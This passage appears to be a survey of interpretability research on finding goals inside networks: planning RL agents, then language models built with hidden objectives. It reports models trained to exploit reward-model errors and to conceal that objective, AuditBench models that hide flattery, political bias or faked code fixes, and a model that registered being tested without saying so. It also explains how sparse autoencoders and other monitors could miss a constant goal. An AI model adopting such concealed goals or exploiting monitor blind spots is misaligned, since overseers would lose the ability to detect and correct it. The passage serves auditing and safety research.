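The network stores candidate plans and their evaluations in the same activations. An activation in a path channel shows which way the path goes, and its strength helps determine whether the path survives. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to a value function, which estimates how much reward an agent can expect. Positive activations spread from the targets and negative ones from the walls, and the network usually keeps the stronger path. In one test, the researchers made the negative activations positive at points where the network was about to abandon part of a path. This kept the neighbouring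 part of the plan active in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones.

The researchers acknowledge limits to the comparison. Expected reward would fall as a path gets longer, but the activations don't. The competition between directions is also biased, and in one example "down" beats "right" when the two paths are equally good. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, more cautiously call the signal "sort of a value function". The activations are a value signal in that they help decide which plan wins, but they don't measure how many points a plan is worth.

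Taufeeque and colleagues also say that their network settles whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. *Pacing outside the box*, an earlier post about the same network, also called it a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires a search, and there is now strong evidence that the network performs one, since it builds alternative paths, abandons those that fail and chooses one.

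The definition of a mesa-optimizer also requires an explicitly represented objective, and the evidence for one in this network is weaker. The network represents where the targets are, but its standard for choosing between paths is spread over the weights that start paths, extend them and make them compete. Researchers haven't found a part that scores complete plans. Someone who accepts an objective built into weights in this way could reasonably call the network a mesa-optimizer, but it is a much better example of learned search than of an objective that researchers could find and replace.

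The range of goals the Sokoban network can pursue is also narrow. It accepts new target squares in every level, but it always tries to put boxes on them. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler network, from the start of the same line of research, that can find a path between any two points in a maze. The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer" but describes its range of goals as too limited for studying more capable learned optimizers.

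Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the channels or explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses, for no obvious reason. Any of these gaps could conceal another part of what the agent prefers.

More recent Sokoban research has also focused on plans. *Looped Actor* (2026) trains a network that repeatedly runs the same layers before it acts, and uses probes to look for the best plan after different numbers of repetitions. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), the best recurrent agent had four layers, compared with eight for the best non-recurrent agent. This would make sense if recurrent agents can carry a partly finished plan from one move to the next. Neither result helps locate the preferences that determine which plan is best.

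### The Craftax player

A Sokoban agent has the same task in every level. Thomas Bush, who had also studied the Sokoban network, chose Craftax for *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* to study an agent that might switch between goals. Craftax rewards players for many achievements, some of which depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. An agent with a general ability to plan might therefore keep its current goal in its activations, where researchers could replace it.

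Bush trained a transformer with about 5 million weights to play the game, then trained linear probes on its activations to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the raw observation. A player's surroundings and inventory often make the next sensible action obvious. Bush also tried to steer the agent by adding the probes' learned directions to its activations, but it didn't pursue the corresponding goals.

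Bush concluded that the agent didn't appear to represent explicit goals. The comparison with observations is weak evidence for this because of Belrose's point about raw inputs. If an observation already reveals the next goal, even a probe that reads a real goal variable can't predict that goal better than a probe on the observation. A fairer test would use situations in which the same observation can lead to different goals, depending on what happened earlier.

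The failed steering is better evidence, but it applies only to the directions and layers Bush tried. A goal can be easier to control at a different place in the network from where it is easy to read.

### Changing what the agent pursues

Bush had more success with the weights. Bush trained copies of the agent further with new rewards, such as points only for killing cows, making torches, mining coal or placing stone on water. This training penalised changes to the weights to keep most of them close to their original values. Bush then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent.

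The original agent did as well at the new task as the retrained copy after receiving between 500 and 50,000 of the copy's weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total. When Bush repeated the retraining with the same reward and five different sets of game worlds, many of the weights that changed most were the same each time. Retraining on similar tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, also changed many of the same weights. An agent that received the transplants for two tasks usually pursued both.

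The experiment compares the original agent with a retrained copy, so it finds weights that can produce a new goal. It doesn't show that the agent stores its goals in these weights, because the old goal could have been somewhere else.

The thermostat shows how this can happen. Suppose the version with 20 in its biases also has a calibration setting c, initially zero, that is added to the room temperature T before it reaches the hidden units. Retraining could raise the target to 22 degrees by setting c to −2 and leaving the biases alone, because 20 − (T − 2) = 22 − T. Transplanting c into the original thermostat would then change its target to 22, even though the old target was in the biases, which never changed.

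The overlap between repeated runs doesn't rule this out, because all the copies started from the same agent and the same weights may have been the easiest to change each time. The scores measure only success at the new task, so they don't show whether the agent gave up its old goals. To find where an old goal was stored, researchers would have to identify it in the original weights, or show that damaging certain weights removes the goal while leaving the agent's skills intact.

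Bush considers the results inconclusive. Some of the transplanted weights might evaluate actions by how well they serve a goal, but Bush thinks they more likely strengthen immediate reactions, such as mining coal when it is nearby, much as shard theory would predict. The weights also seem to be specific to particular tasks, with no single place where someone could insert an arbitrary goal.

### Subgoals an agent has to infer

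The Craftax agent's next goal changes during play, but the agent doesn't seem to have learned a replaceable goal variable. If the observation already shows what to do next, the weights can map the observation directly to an action. A goal variable is more useful when a network has to remember or infer its goal.

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google trained models to predict the actions of agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order. The training data did not include the agents' goals, so a model had to infer from an agent's moves which location the agent was heading for. In a grid world, linear probes could decode this subgoal from the model's activations, and they assigned the correct subgoal a higher probability as the agent made more moves.

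The researchers then trained a controller for each subgoal. Each controller changed the activations e at one layer to e + Ue, where U is a learned matrix, without changing the model's weights. The researchers switched on the controllers in the right order to make the model complete longer tasks, with subgoals in orders it had never seen. The probes worked well from the middle of the model to its last layer, but the controllers worked best near the middle. This is one reason to be cautious about interpreting Bush's failed attempt at steering.

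The controllers may supply some of the information themselves, since Kobayashi and colleagues trained them separately for each subgoal. The models also learned by imitating other agents, not from rewards. Even so, they had to track a subgoal that varied and that no single observation revealed, and that subgoal could be read from their activations.

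## What was found inside language models given a hidden or stated goal

Researchers had to work out the goals of the maze solver and the Craftax player from their behaviour before looking for those goals inside the networks. With a language model, researchers can choose the goal themselves, by training the model to pursue it or by writing it in the prompt, and then check whether their tools find it. They call a model deliberately given a known flaw or goal a model organism.

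### A model trained to please its grader

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model with a hidden objective for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025. Companies often train chat models against a reward model, a separate network that imitates human judges and scores the chat model's replies. Reward models make mistakes, and the researchers wanted a model whose objective was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when it knew users wouldn't want the result.

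The researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained it further on invented documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and a food blog. The documents discussed a fictional Oxford study that had found 52 errors in reward models. Reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, numbers with a needless decimal place ("August has 31.0 days") and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with example replies and then with reinforcement learning. One of the 47 was a supposed tendency to give lower scores to replies that blame a model's behaviour on flawed training, so exploiting it meant keeping the objective secret. The researchers also trained the model to resist attempts to make it reveal the objective.

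The other five errors appeared in the documents, but the later training never deliberately rewarded the model for exploiting them. The model began to exploit them anyway, for example by ending an answer about law schools with advice to call 911 after witnessing a crime. In a version trained without the documents, the rate of exploiting these five errors rose only from 17% to 20%, so most of the effect depended on the documents. A few of the example replies had exploited these errors by mistake, but a version trained without any example replies also came to exploit them.

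Another test used errors that the model had never read about. The researchers put several news articles in the prompt, one of which reported a new preference, such as one for blocks of code. This article attributed the preference either to reward models or to another group, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The researchers then asked the model about a different article. The model was more likely to follow the preference in its answer when it had been attributed to reward models.

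Forty-seven separate habits would not produce these results. Something in the network must connect the information that reward models favor a behavior with doing that behavior, even when the information comes only from the prompt. Information in the prompt has to pass through the activations, but the tendency to act on it could be entirely in the weights. Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimizer that "points to" its training objective also combines information about what to pursue with a tendency to pursue it. Marks and colleagues' definition of an objective doesn't specify where either part is, because it requires only that the model behave consistently with the objective in many settings, including new ones.

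### What the auditors found

The researchers then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective. Three teams received the weights and a sample of the training data, in which about one text in 10,000 was an invented document. The fourth could only send text to the model and read its replies.

| Team | Access | What led it to the documents | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
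| 1 | Weights and data | A latent that was active on a sentence about AI misbehaviour | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Latents, plus prompts that began the model's reply for it | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prompts that began the model's reply for it, and text searches of the data | 10 |
| 4 | The model's replies only | It never found them | More than 70 |

All three teams with the data succeeded, and the key step for each was finding the documents. They could then complete the list of errors by searching the data or asking the model. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours, although the model would describe all 52 errors when asked directly about the Oxford study.

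Team 1's result was the work of one researcher, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which latents were active at the full stop. The researcher went through almost 200 of them before reaching one about reward-model errors. People usually interpret a latent by reading the training texts on which it is most active, and for this latent those texts were the invented documents. The latent didn't spell out the objective. It led the researcher to documents that did, and it could do so because the dictionary's own training data included them. (This particular dictionary was a type of crosscoder.)

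Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence to find the documents without access to the model. A small, unrelated language model ranked the training texts by how close they were in meaning to the sentence, and an invented document came 20th. A search like this can't reveal what the audited model knows. Team 1's latent may also have been responding only to the subject of AI systems behaving badly.

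The latents did better than the search on conversations that never mention AI. Searching with examples of the model exploiting an error usually failed to find the documents. But when the researchers gave the model a conversation in which the assistant adds chocolate to an omelette, a latent about reward-model errors ranked 18th out of a million by total activity. They also asked the model 100 ordinary questions and recorded the activations at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Of the 83 latents that were active there more than 90% of the time, two were about reward-model errors. These results are better evidence that the latents reflect something in the model rather than in the text it is given. However, they come from a sparse autoencoder that the researchers trained after the game, again on text that included the documents.

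This dictionary was trained without chats and learned better latents for reward-model errors than the dictionaries from the game, whose training data included some chats. Marks and colleagues suggest that chats may cause different aspects of the Assistant to merge into a single "Assistant" latent. A goal that never changes would be expected to merge in this way, because training puts little pressure on a dictionary to separate something active in every chat from the chat format.

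### Active in every chat

Anthropic researchers also traced how the same model produced particular replies. They used a transcoder trained on ordinary text and the invented documents, but not on chats. One of its latents was active almost exclusively on text about the Oxford study or the errors it described. When they gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as a chat, this latent was active every time. Without the chat format, it was active for only one of the 100, which asked for a poem, and one of the errors concerns poems.

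Within chats, this latent is on whatever the user asks, like the thermostat's dial glued at 20. Training produced this activation even though a network doesn't need one for something that stays the same. The researchers could recognise it because it was off in most ordinary text and on in the documents, which gave the transcoder variation to learn from.

The researchers then suppressed this latent and others related to reward-model errors. In one chat, the probability that the model would add a verse about its own poem fell from about 48% to 12%. After an answer about law schools, the share of samples in which the model told users to call 911 fell from 42% to 6%, and the share in which it encouraged them to vote fell from 56% to 0%.

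When asked to name the best ingredient for a soup in one word, the model answered "Chocolate", but here the latents about reward-model errors contributed only weakly. Latents for recipes and herbs promoted the word directly, so the model would have had some tendency to say it even without the latents about reward-model errors. Those latents still had some influence, since steering against them changed the answer to "vegetables". The researchers had trained the model to put chocolate in recipes, but they had never trained it to add verses to poems or mention 911. The same training therefore seems to have produced both a habit in the weights for the behaviour it rewarded and a more general mechanism that relies on a concept in the activations.

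### The objective or its subject matter

The latents clearly represent reward-model errors, but that doesn't make them the objective. A model taught from the same documents and then trained to avoid all the errors would also need to represent them while chatting, and suppressing the latents would change its behaviour too.

The two models would differ in how the rest of the network used the latents. The circuit analysis gives some evidence about this. In the poetry example, the latents about reward-model errors combine with latents about poetry to activate others that add something to a finished text. That connection pushes the model towards exploiting the error, and someone who read only the latents' labels wouldn't know about it.

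Steering gave less consistent results. Marks and colleagues found that, for some reward-model errors, strengthening a latent about such errors made the reply that exploited the error less likely. This result, which they couldn't explain, makes it hard to interpret the latents as controlling how strongly the model pursues its objective. A better test for an explicit goal would be to replace these latents with a representation of what some other group likes and see whether the model then served that group across many kinds of request.

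The latents were also clear partly because the dictionary had been trained on the documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary dictionary in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents, then trained it to prefer replies that exploited the errors, again holding out five errors. The model exploited those five too, and after secrecy training it almost never confessed. The researchers then examined it with a sparse autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on the original Llama model and a large set of ordinary conversations.

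Feature 30277 stood out among the 20 latents most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. It was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, used a needless decimal point, recommended films or told users to vote. It was also active on the invented documents. But in the original model, it was active mainly on text about machine learning, chemistry and other technical or scientific subjects.

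One explanation is that the model adds a lot of technical detail when it exploits the errors, and the latent responds to that detail as it always did. That would explain the decimal points but not the film recommendations. Another is that training gave an existing direction a new use. Even then, the latent shows when the model exploits an error, which is not quite the same as representing the objective behind it. An auditor who knew only the latent's usual meaning might have ignored it. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an auditing game, and say they are unsure whether finding the latent would have helped a team discover the goal.

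### Goals taught by example

A goal is probably easier to find when the model was trained on documents that describe it. In practice, a model's training data might not describe its goal at all. Several of the same researchers compared the two situations in a larger set of models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

The set contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. Half learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an AI system had shown it. The other half learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the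 rest.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about what it was hiding. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. On models with weaker secrecy training, tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the model had learned from documents, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% if it had learned from examples. With stronger secrecy training, these tools slightly lowered the success rate on both kinds of model. Sparse autoencoders in particular gave little benefit on any kind of model.

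The clearest success for sparse autoencoders was on a model that had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The latents it saw concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. From these the agent could infer the topic and perhaps something of the model's attitude, but it had to question the model to discover that the model opposed regulation specifically when the subject was AI.

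Another model cheated on coding problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. One latent was for the input and output formats of programming-contest problems. This was directly relevant, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tools and agents, because a tool can produce useful evidence that the agent fails to turn into the right hypothesis. The low success rates therefore don't show that the activations lacked the information.

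The choice of prompts may also have made some behaviours harder to find. The autoencoder tool recorded activations on 50 questions that investigators might ask any model. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally, and none of the tools that used activations helped to find it. If no question involved an Anthropic researcher, there may have been nothing relevant in the activations. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation worked far better, because the model wrote users who said they were from Anthropic.

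Some evidence also indicates that models can represent a behaviour they learned only from examples. Before secrecy training, models whose training had never described their behaviour sometimes confessed to it when asked. They confessed less readily than models trained on documents describing the behaviour, which suggests that the descriptions made it easier to put into words.

However, many of the 14 behaviours could be habits rather than goals. A model might always flatter users without trying to achieve anything by it. *AuditBench* tests whether an investigator can identify a behaviour. Unlike the experiment with reward-model errors, it doesn't test whether the model finds new ways to reach the same end. It is better evidence about how hard hidden tendencies are to find than about where a model stores an objective.

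### Goals stated in the prompt

When the goal is in the prompt, the model's activations have to carry at least the parts of the goal that vary from prompt to prompt. Arghal and colleagues asked a language model to move across a grid, and found information in its activations about both the location of the goal square and the model's route.

They trained a small decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves, all at once, from the activations at three tokens. The decoder predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations just after the agent finished reasoning, compared with 41.5% from activations before the reasoning began and 25% for random guessing. The best decoder got the first five moves all correct only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. For plans of this length, activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions than those from after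 it.

The accuracy of the decoded grid map also fell during the reasoning, from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from representing its surroundings and a rough route to choosing the next step. If so, whether researchers can read a goal may depend on when they look. Larger decoders weren't consistently better, which makes it less likely that the decoders computed the route themselves from information about the grid.

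The researchers also checked the agent's mistakes against the decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. In these cases, the agent may have been pursuing the stated goal with an inaccurate idea of where things were. Some wrong moves would fit the decoded map by chance, though, because there are only four possible moves and two are often equally good.

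The agent also tended to collect keys it didn't need, which the prompt hadn't asked for. In some grids, it had to collect a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its unnecessary moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the agent collected it 67.3% of the time.

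Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. That association would be much the same in every grid, unlike the position of the goal square. The researchers probed for the layout of the grid and the agent's plan, so their probes would not identify a standing attraction to keys. They discovered the attraction by adding a key that had no use.

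### Turning activations into text

Some newer tools use a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences, which probes and dictionaries don't do. One such tool is an activation oracle, a language model that receives activations from the model under study and answers an investigator's questions about them.

In *AuditBench*, activation oracles were one of the two most helpful tools that used activations, and the agent did better with them than without extra tools on 8 of the 14 behaviours. They helped it find the hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, compared with 8 for the sparse autoencoder, but two tools that didn't look inside the model each helped it do so in 15. Sheshadri and colleagues also had to filter the oracles' descriptions in several stages, because there were too many and much of what they contained was noise.

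Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed a different method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation vector into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original:

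activation h → description in words → reconstructed activation ĥ.

The training rewards a description if it helps the second copy recover the activation, so nobody has to supply a correct description. This also means the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with other methods.

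Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers examined the model with natural language autoencoders and found cases in which its activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. On an automated auditing benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these autoencoders did better than agents with the baseline tools, and they could succeed without access to the model's training data. This was an advance on the 2025 auditing game, in which every successful team relied on finding documents in the training data.

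Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that more capable models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output would reveal less. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly. Investigations of real incidents also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic says the team's techniques for describing a model's inner workings in plain language make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect.

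These tools are well suited to detecting a belief about being tested, because the belief is present in some conversations and absent from others. A constant goal could be harder for a natural language autoencoder to describe. Suppose the goal adds (0, 12) to the activations in every chat, while the conversation adds (9, 0) in one chat and (16, 0) in another. The description needs to include only the 9 or the 16, because the second copy of the model can learn to add (0, 12) every time. The reconstruction would then be perfect even if the description left out the goal.

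Training the autoencoder on other kinds of text as well as chats would help only partly. Its description would then have to indicate whether the goal's contribution was present, but it could do that just by saying that the text was a chat. The autoencoder might still mention the goal, since nothing in its training prevents this, and the benchmark result shows that agents can use such descriptions to uncover at least one model's hidden misalignment. But a description that leaves out a goal is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

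## What sparse autoencoders would show and miss

A natural language autoencoder can leave a constant goal out of its descriptions because its training never requires it to mention the goal. Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness, but their training rule is simple enough that we can calculate when a goal would get its own latent.

### The training rule

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a list of coefficients f, one for each latent, and uses them to rebuild the vector. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives the standard form:

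f = max(0, W_e x + b_e) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The coefficient f_i is how strongly latent i is active, and it is never negative. The columns of W_d are the latents' directions. The decoder bias, b_d, is a fixed vector that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

over many recorded activations, where d_i is the direction of latent i. The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the total activation of the latents, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how much sparsity matters. Including the length of each direction, ‖d_i‖, stops training from shrinking the penalty by combining tiny coefficients with very long directions.

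An active latent adds a sparsity penalty to the loss, but the decoder bias does not.

### When a goal would get a latent

Suppose a goal adds 3 units along one direction of the activations on a fraction p of tokens, and nothing on the rest. For simplicity, we ignore everything else in the activations, set λ to 1, give every latent a direction of length 1, and assume the autoencoder has one spare latent.

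The autoencoder could use the latent to mark the goal's presence. A coefficient of f then leaves an error of (3 − f)² and adds a penalty of f. Their sum is smallest when f is 2.5, where it is 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. Only tokens with the goal add this loss, so the average loss over all tokens is 2.75p.

Without the latent, the autoencoder does best by setting the bias to the average, 3p, which leaves an error of 9p(1 − p). It could also put all 3 units in the bias and use a latent pointing the opposite way to mark tokens where the goal is absent, for an average loss of 2.75(1 − p).

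| Share of tokens with the goal | Bias alone | Latent marks presence | Latent marks absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.14 | 2.61 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.48 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.75 | 0 (never active) |

If the goal is present on 5% of tokens, it gets a latent, and someone could identify it from the texts that activate it. If the goal is always present, the bias reproduces it perfectly, much as a layer's biases can replace a constant activation. At 90%, the cheapest solution is a latent that is active only when the goal is missing. Someone who looked up its most activating texts would find a collection of texts without the goal, and might never ask what the others had in common. (Fine-tuning the bias improves the best option in each row by less than 0.01.)

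Real autoencoders have a limited number of latents, so a goal also has to compete for one with everything else in the activations. Giving the goal a latent lowers the average loss by 0.29 when the goal is present on 5% of tokens, but by only about 0.006 when it is present on 99.9%, the same as when it is present on 0.1%.

Newer training rules don't change the pattern. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a tanh-based penalty that depends mainly on whether a latent is active and very little on how strongly. With the penalty again multiplied by 1, the lowest-penalty options are still to mark the goal's presence when it is present 5% of the time (a penalty of about 0.05) and its absence when it is present 90% of the time (about 0.10). TopK autoencoders have no such penalty but allow only k latents to be active at once. A latent for a constant would take up one of those k places on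 every token, whereas the bias takes up none.

Training doesn't always reach the cheapest solution, though. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) split the input to each latent into two parts,

w·μ + w·(x − μ),

where w is the latent's encoder weights and μ is the average activation vector. If μ is very large, the constant part dominates at the start of training. Latents aligned with μ are then active on every input, and those pointing away from it are never active, until the bias has slowly absorbed μ. In AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins, 98% of latents started out inactive. Subtracting μ from the activations before training reduced this to under 5%. The language models in the study had much less trouble, and Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders on all of them without leaving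 any latents permanently inactive.

A latent that is active on every input may therefore only mean that the bias hasn't finished learning. Subtracting μ before training fixes this, but it also removes any constant goal vector. Looking for the goal in μ or in the bias wouldn't help much, because each is a single vector that combines everything constant. For example, a bias of (3, 4) could be a goal of (3, 0) plus a formatting signal of (0, 4), or any other pair of vectors with the same sum.

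### Choosing the training text

The fraction p depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two autoencoders trained on activations from the same small chat model, one using web text and the other using real chats. It tests how well each captures a direction known to control whether the model refuses a request. Reconstructing that direction better than a single latent from the chat autoencoder took more than 32 latents from the web-text autoencoder. Removing the chat autoencoder's best refusal latent from the model also bypassed refusals slightly better than removing the known direction. The text mattered more than the model, because an autoencoder trained on the base model's activations on chats still did better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. The paper suggests that harmful requests are too rare in web text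 to be given one of about 32,000 latents.

Training on specialised text can help in other fields too. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders only on medical questions and answers. These explained up to 20% more of the variation in the activations than autoencoders trained on broad text. They argue that broad text forces an autoencoder to use its latents for common, generic patterns.

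However, training only on chats would make it harder for the autoencoder to learn a latent for a goal that is active in every chat. More chats give the autoencoder more examples of the contrast between refusing and not refusing, but a constant goal would be active in all of them, so p would be 100%. This may partly explain why, in the work on Anthropic's model with a hidden objective, the dictionary trained without chats learned better latents for reward-model errors.

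A mixture of chats and other text avoids that extreme but creates another problem. Suppose the activations in every chat include 3 units along the goal's direction and 4 units along a perpendicular direction for the chat format. With λ at 1, separate latents for the two would add 2.75 + 3.75 = 6.5 to the loss per chat token. A single latent along their sum, which has length 5, would add only 4.75. The autoencoder would therefore learn one latent for both, and a researcher would probably label it "chat".

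Even a latent that represents the goal may fail to activate when it should. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent that seemed to be active on words beginning with S but was not active on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the first latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Training encourages this because the penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. Chanin and colleagues found the same effect in every language-model autoencoder they tested.

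In the same way, latents for things that happen only in chats, such as a user asking for a recipe, could absorb a goal that is active in all chats. A monitor that tracked only the goal's own latent could then miss some conversations in which the goal was active.

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether a sparse autoencoder has mixed features together. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 known features, about 11 of which were active at a time. An autoencoder allowed only five active latents mixed correlated features together and had a squared error of 2.73. An autoencoder with the same limit that was given the correct feature directions had a higher error, 4.88. They think most autoencoders in common use allow too few active latents.

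Researchers can also train an autoencoder on the average activations over a whole turn of a conversation instead of on single tokens, as the June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the two sets of latents, it chose the averaged version as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. Averaging should make it easier to find an aim that persists through one conversation and differs in the next, but an aim present in every turn could still end up in the autoencoder's bias term.

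### Dense latents

The calculation suggests that latents active on nearly every token should be rare in a well-trained dictionary. Real dictionaries do contain many latents active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and researchers were unsure whether these dense latents were a by-product of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this by removing the directions covered by dense latents from a Gemma model's activations and training a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents seem to reflect something in the model.

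Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Training would produce such a pair for a quantity that is always present but varies. The bias can supply the quantity's average, and because coefficients can't be negative, the autoencoder needs one latent for values above the average and another for values below it. The dense latents that Sun and colleagues could explain track quantities like this, including position in the sentence, the type of word, the first letter of the next word and the model's uncertainty about its prediction.

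None of these is a goal, but more than half the dense latents remain unexplained. The unexplained ones could include a value signal, which would rise and fall as the model's prospects changed. They are much less likely to include a goal that contributes the same amount to every token.

Some pairs of latents seem to change their meaning from text to text. In one passage, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from a search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Strengthening one side of such a pair often moved the model's continuation toward the topic that side marked in that passage. When a judge was given examples from other passages, it couldn't tell which side the continuations matched in 53% to 80% of cases, compared with about 2% to 5% when the examples came from the same passage. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these latents have a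 fixed meaning that is hard to put into words.

If a model stored its current aim in an activation direction like this, the autoencoder would have latents for it. But the texts that activated those latents most strongly might have nothing obvious in common, so an auditor could easily dismiss the latents as noise.

Some researchers have tried to remove dense latents by penalising them. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that splitting them into rarer latents might make a dictionary easier to read while taking it further from what the model uses. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the space dense latents cover stays stable when researchers retrain with a different random seed, but the individual latents change. This is a reason to be careful about treating any one of them as a separate item in the model.

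### Features of the activations and features of the model

Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, working at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a broader criticism in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025). They distinguish features of the activations, which describe patterns in the recorded numbers, from features of the model, which the network's own computations use. They argue, with four examples, that methods studying each layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations.

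A network might treat two input numbers, x and y, as unrelated even when the points (x, y) always lie on a complicated curve. An autoencoder could still learn latents for different stretches of the curve, though nothing in the network depends on the curve.

The network might instead use a curve but divide it differently from the autoencoder. An autoencoder with 500 latents could assign each to a short stretch of the curve, while the network uses 100 directions and divides the curve more finely where precision matters. The interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful in *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*. It accepts that straight directions are not the basic units of a network's representations, but thinks an autoencoder's latents can still help researchers see more complicated shapes.

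Combinations cause a similar mismatch. If a network represents red and blue squares and circles, its later layers might use colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four latents would learn one for each combination, such as "red square", because then only one latent has to be active at a time. If an agent sometimes seeks cheese and sometimes a gem, either nearby or far away, an autoencoder might similarly learn one latent for each combination, such as "seeking nearby cheese". The latents' labels would reveal the goals, but switching the goal would require editing more than one latent.

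The remaining example is a layer that computes x². Chughtai and Bushnaq use ten hidden units, but three are enough for whole numbers from 0 to 3:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), h₃ = max(0, x − 2), and output = h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃.

When x is 3, the hidden units hold (3, 2, 1) and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. When x is 2, they hold (2, 1, 0) and the output is 4. The next layer uses only the direction (1, 2, 2), but that direction doesn't stand out in the hidden activations. If the outgoing weights were (1, 0, 0), the output would be x instead of x², but the hidden activations would be the same, so an autoencoder trained on them would produce the same dictionary.

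In a large network, the unused directions would be harder to recognise. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a layer of 40,000 units that computes 80,000 functions at once, each spread over ten units. A dictionary might contain many latents that each seem related to some task, but only a few that match the results later layers use.

The goal of Colognese's star-seeking planner poses the same problem. If the outgoing weights of its hidden units were +1 instead of −1, the mouse would flee from the star. The two versions would have identical hidden activations when considering the same plans in the same mazes, so an autoencoder trained on those activations could not distinguish the goal of reaching the star from that of avoiding it.

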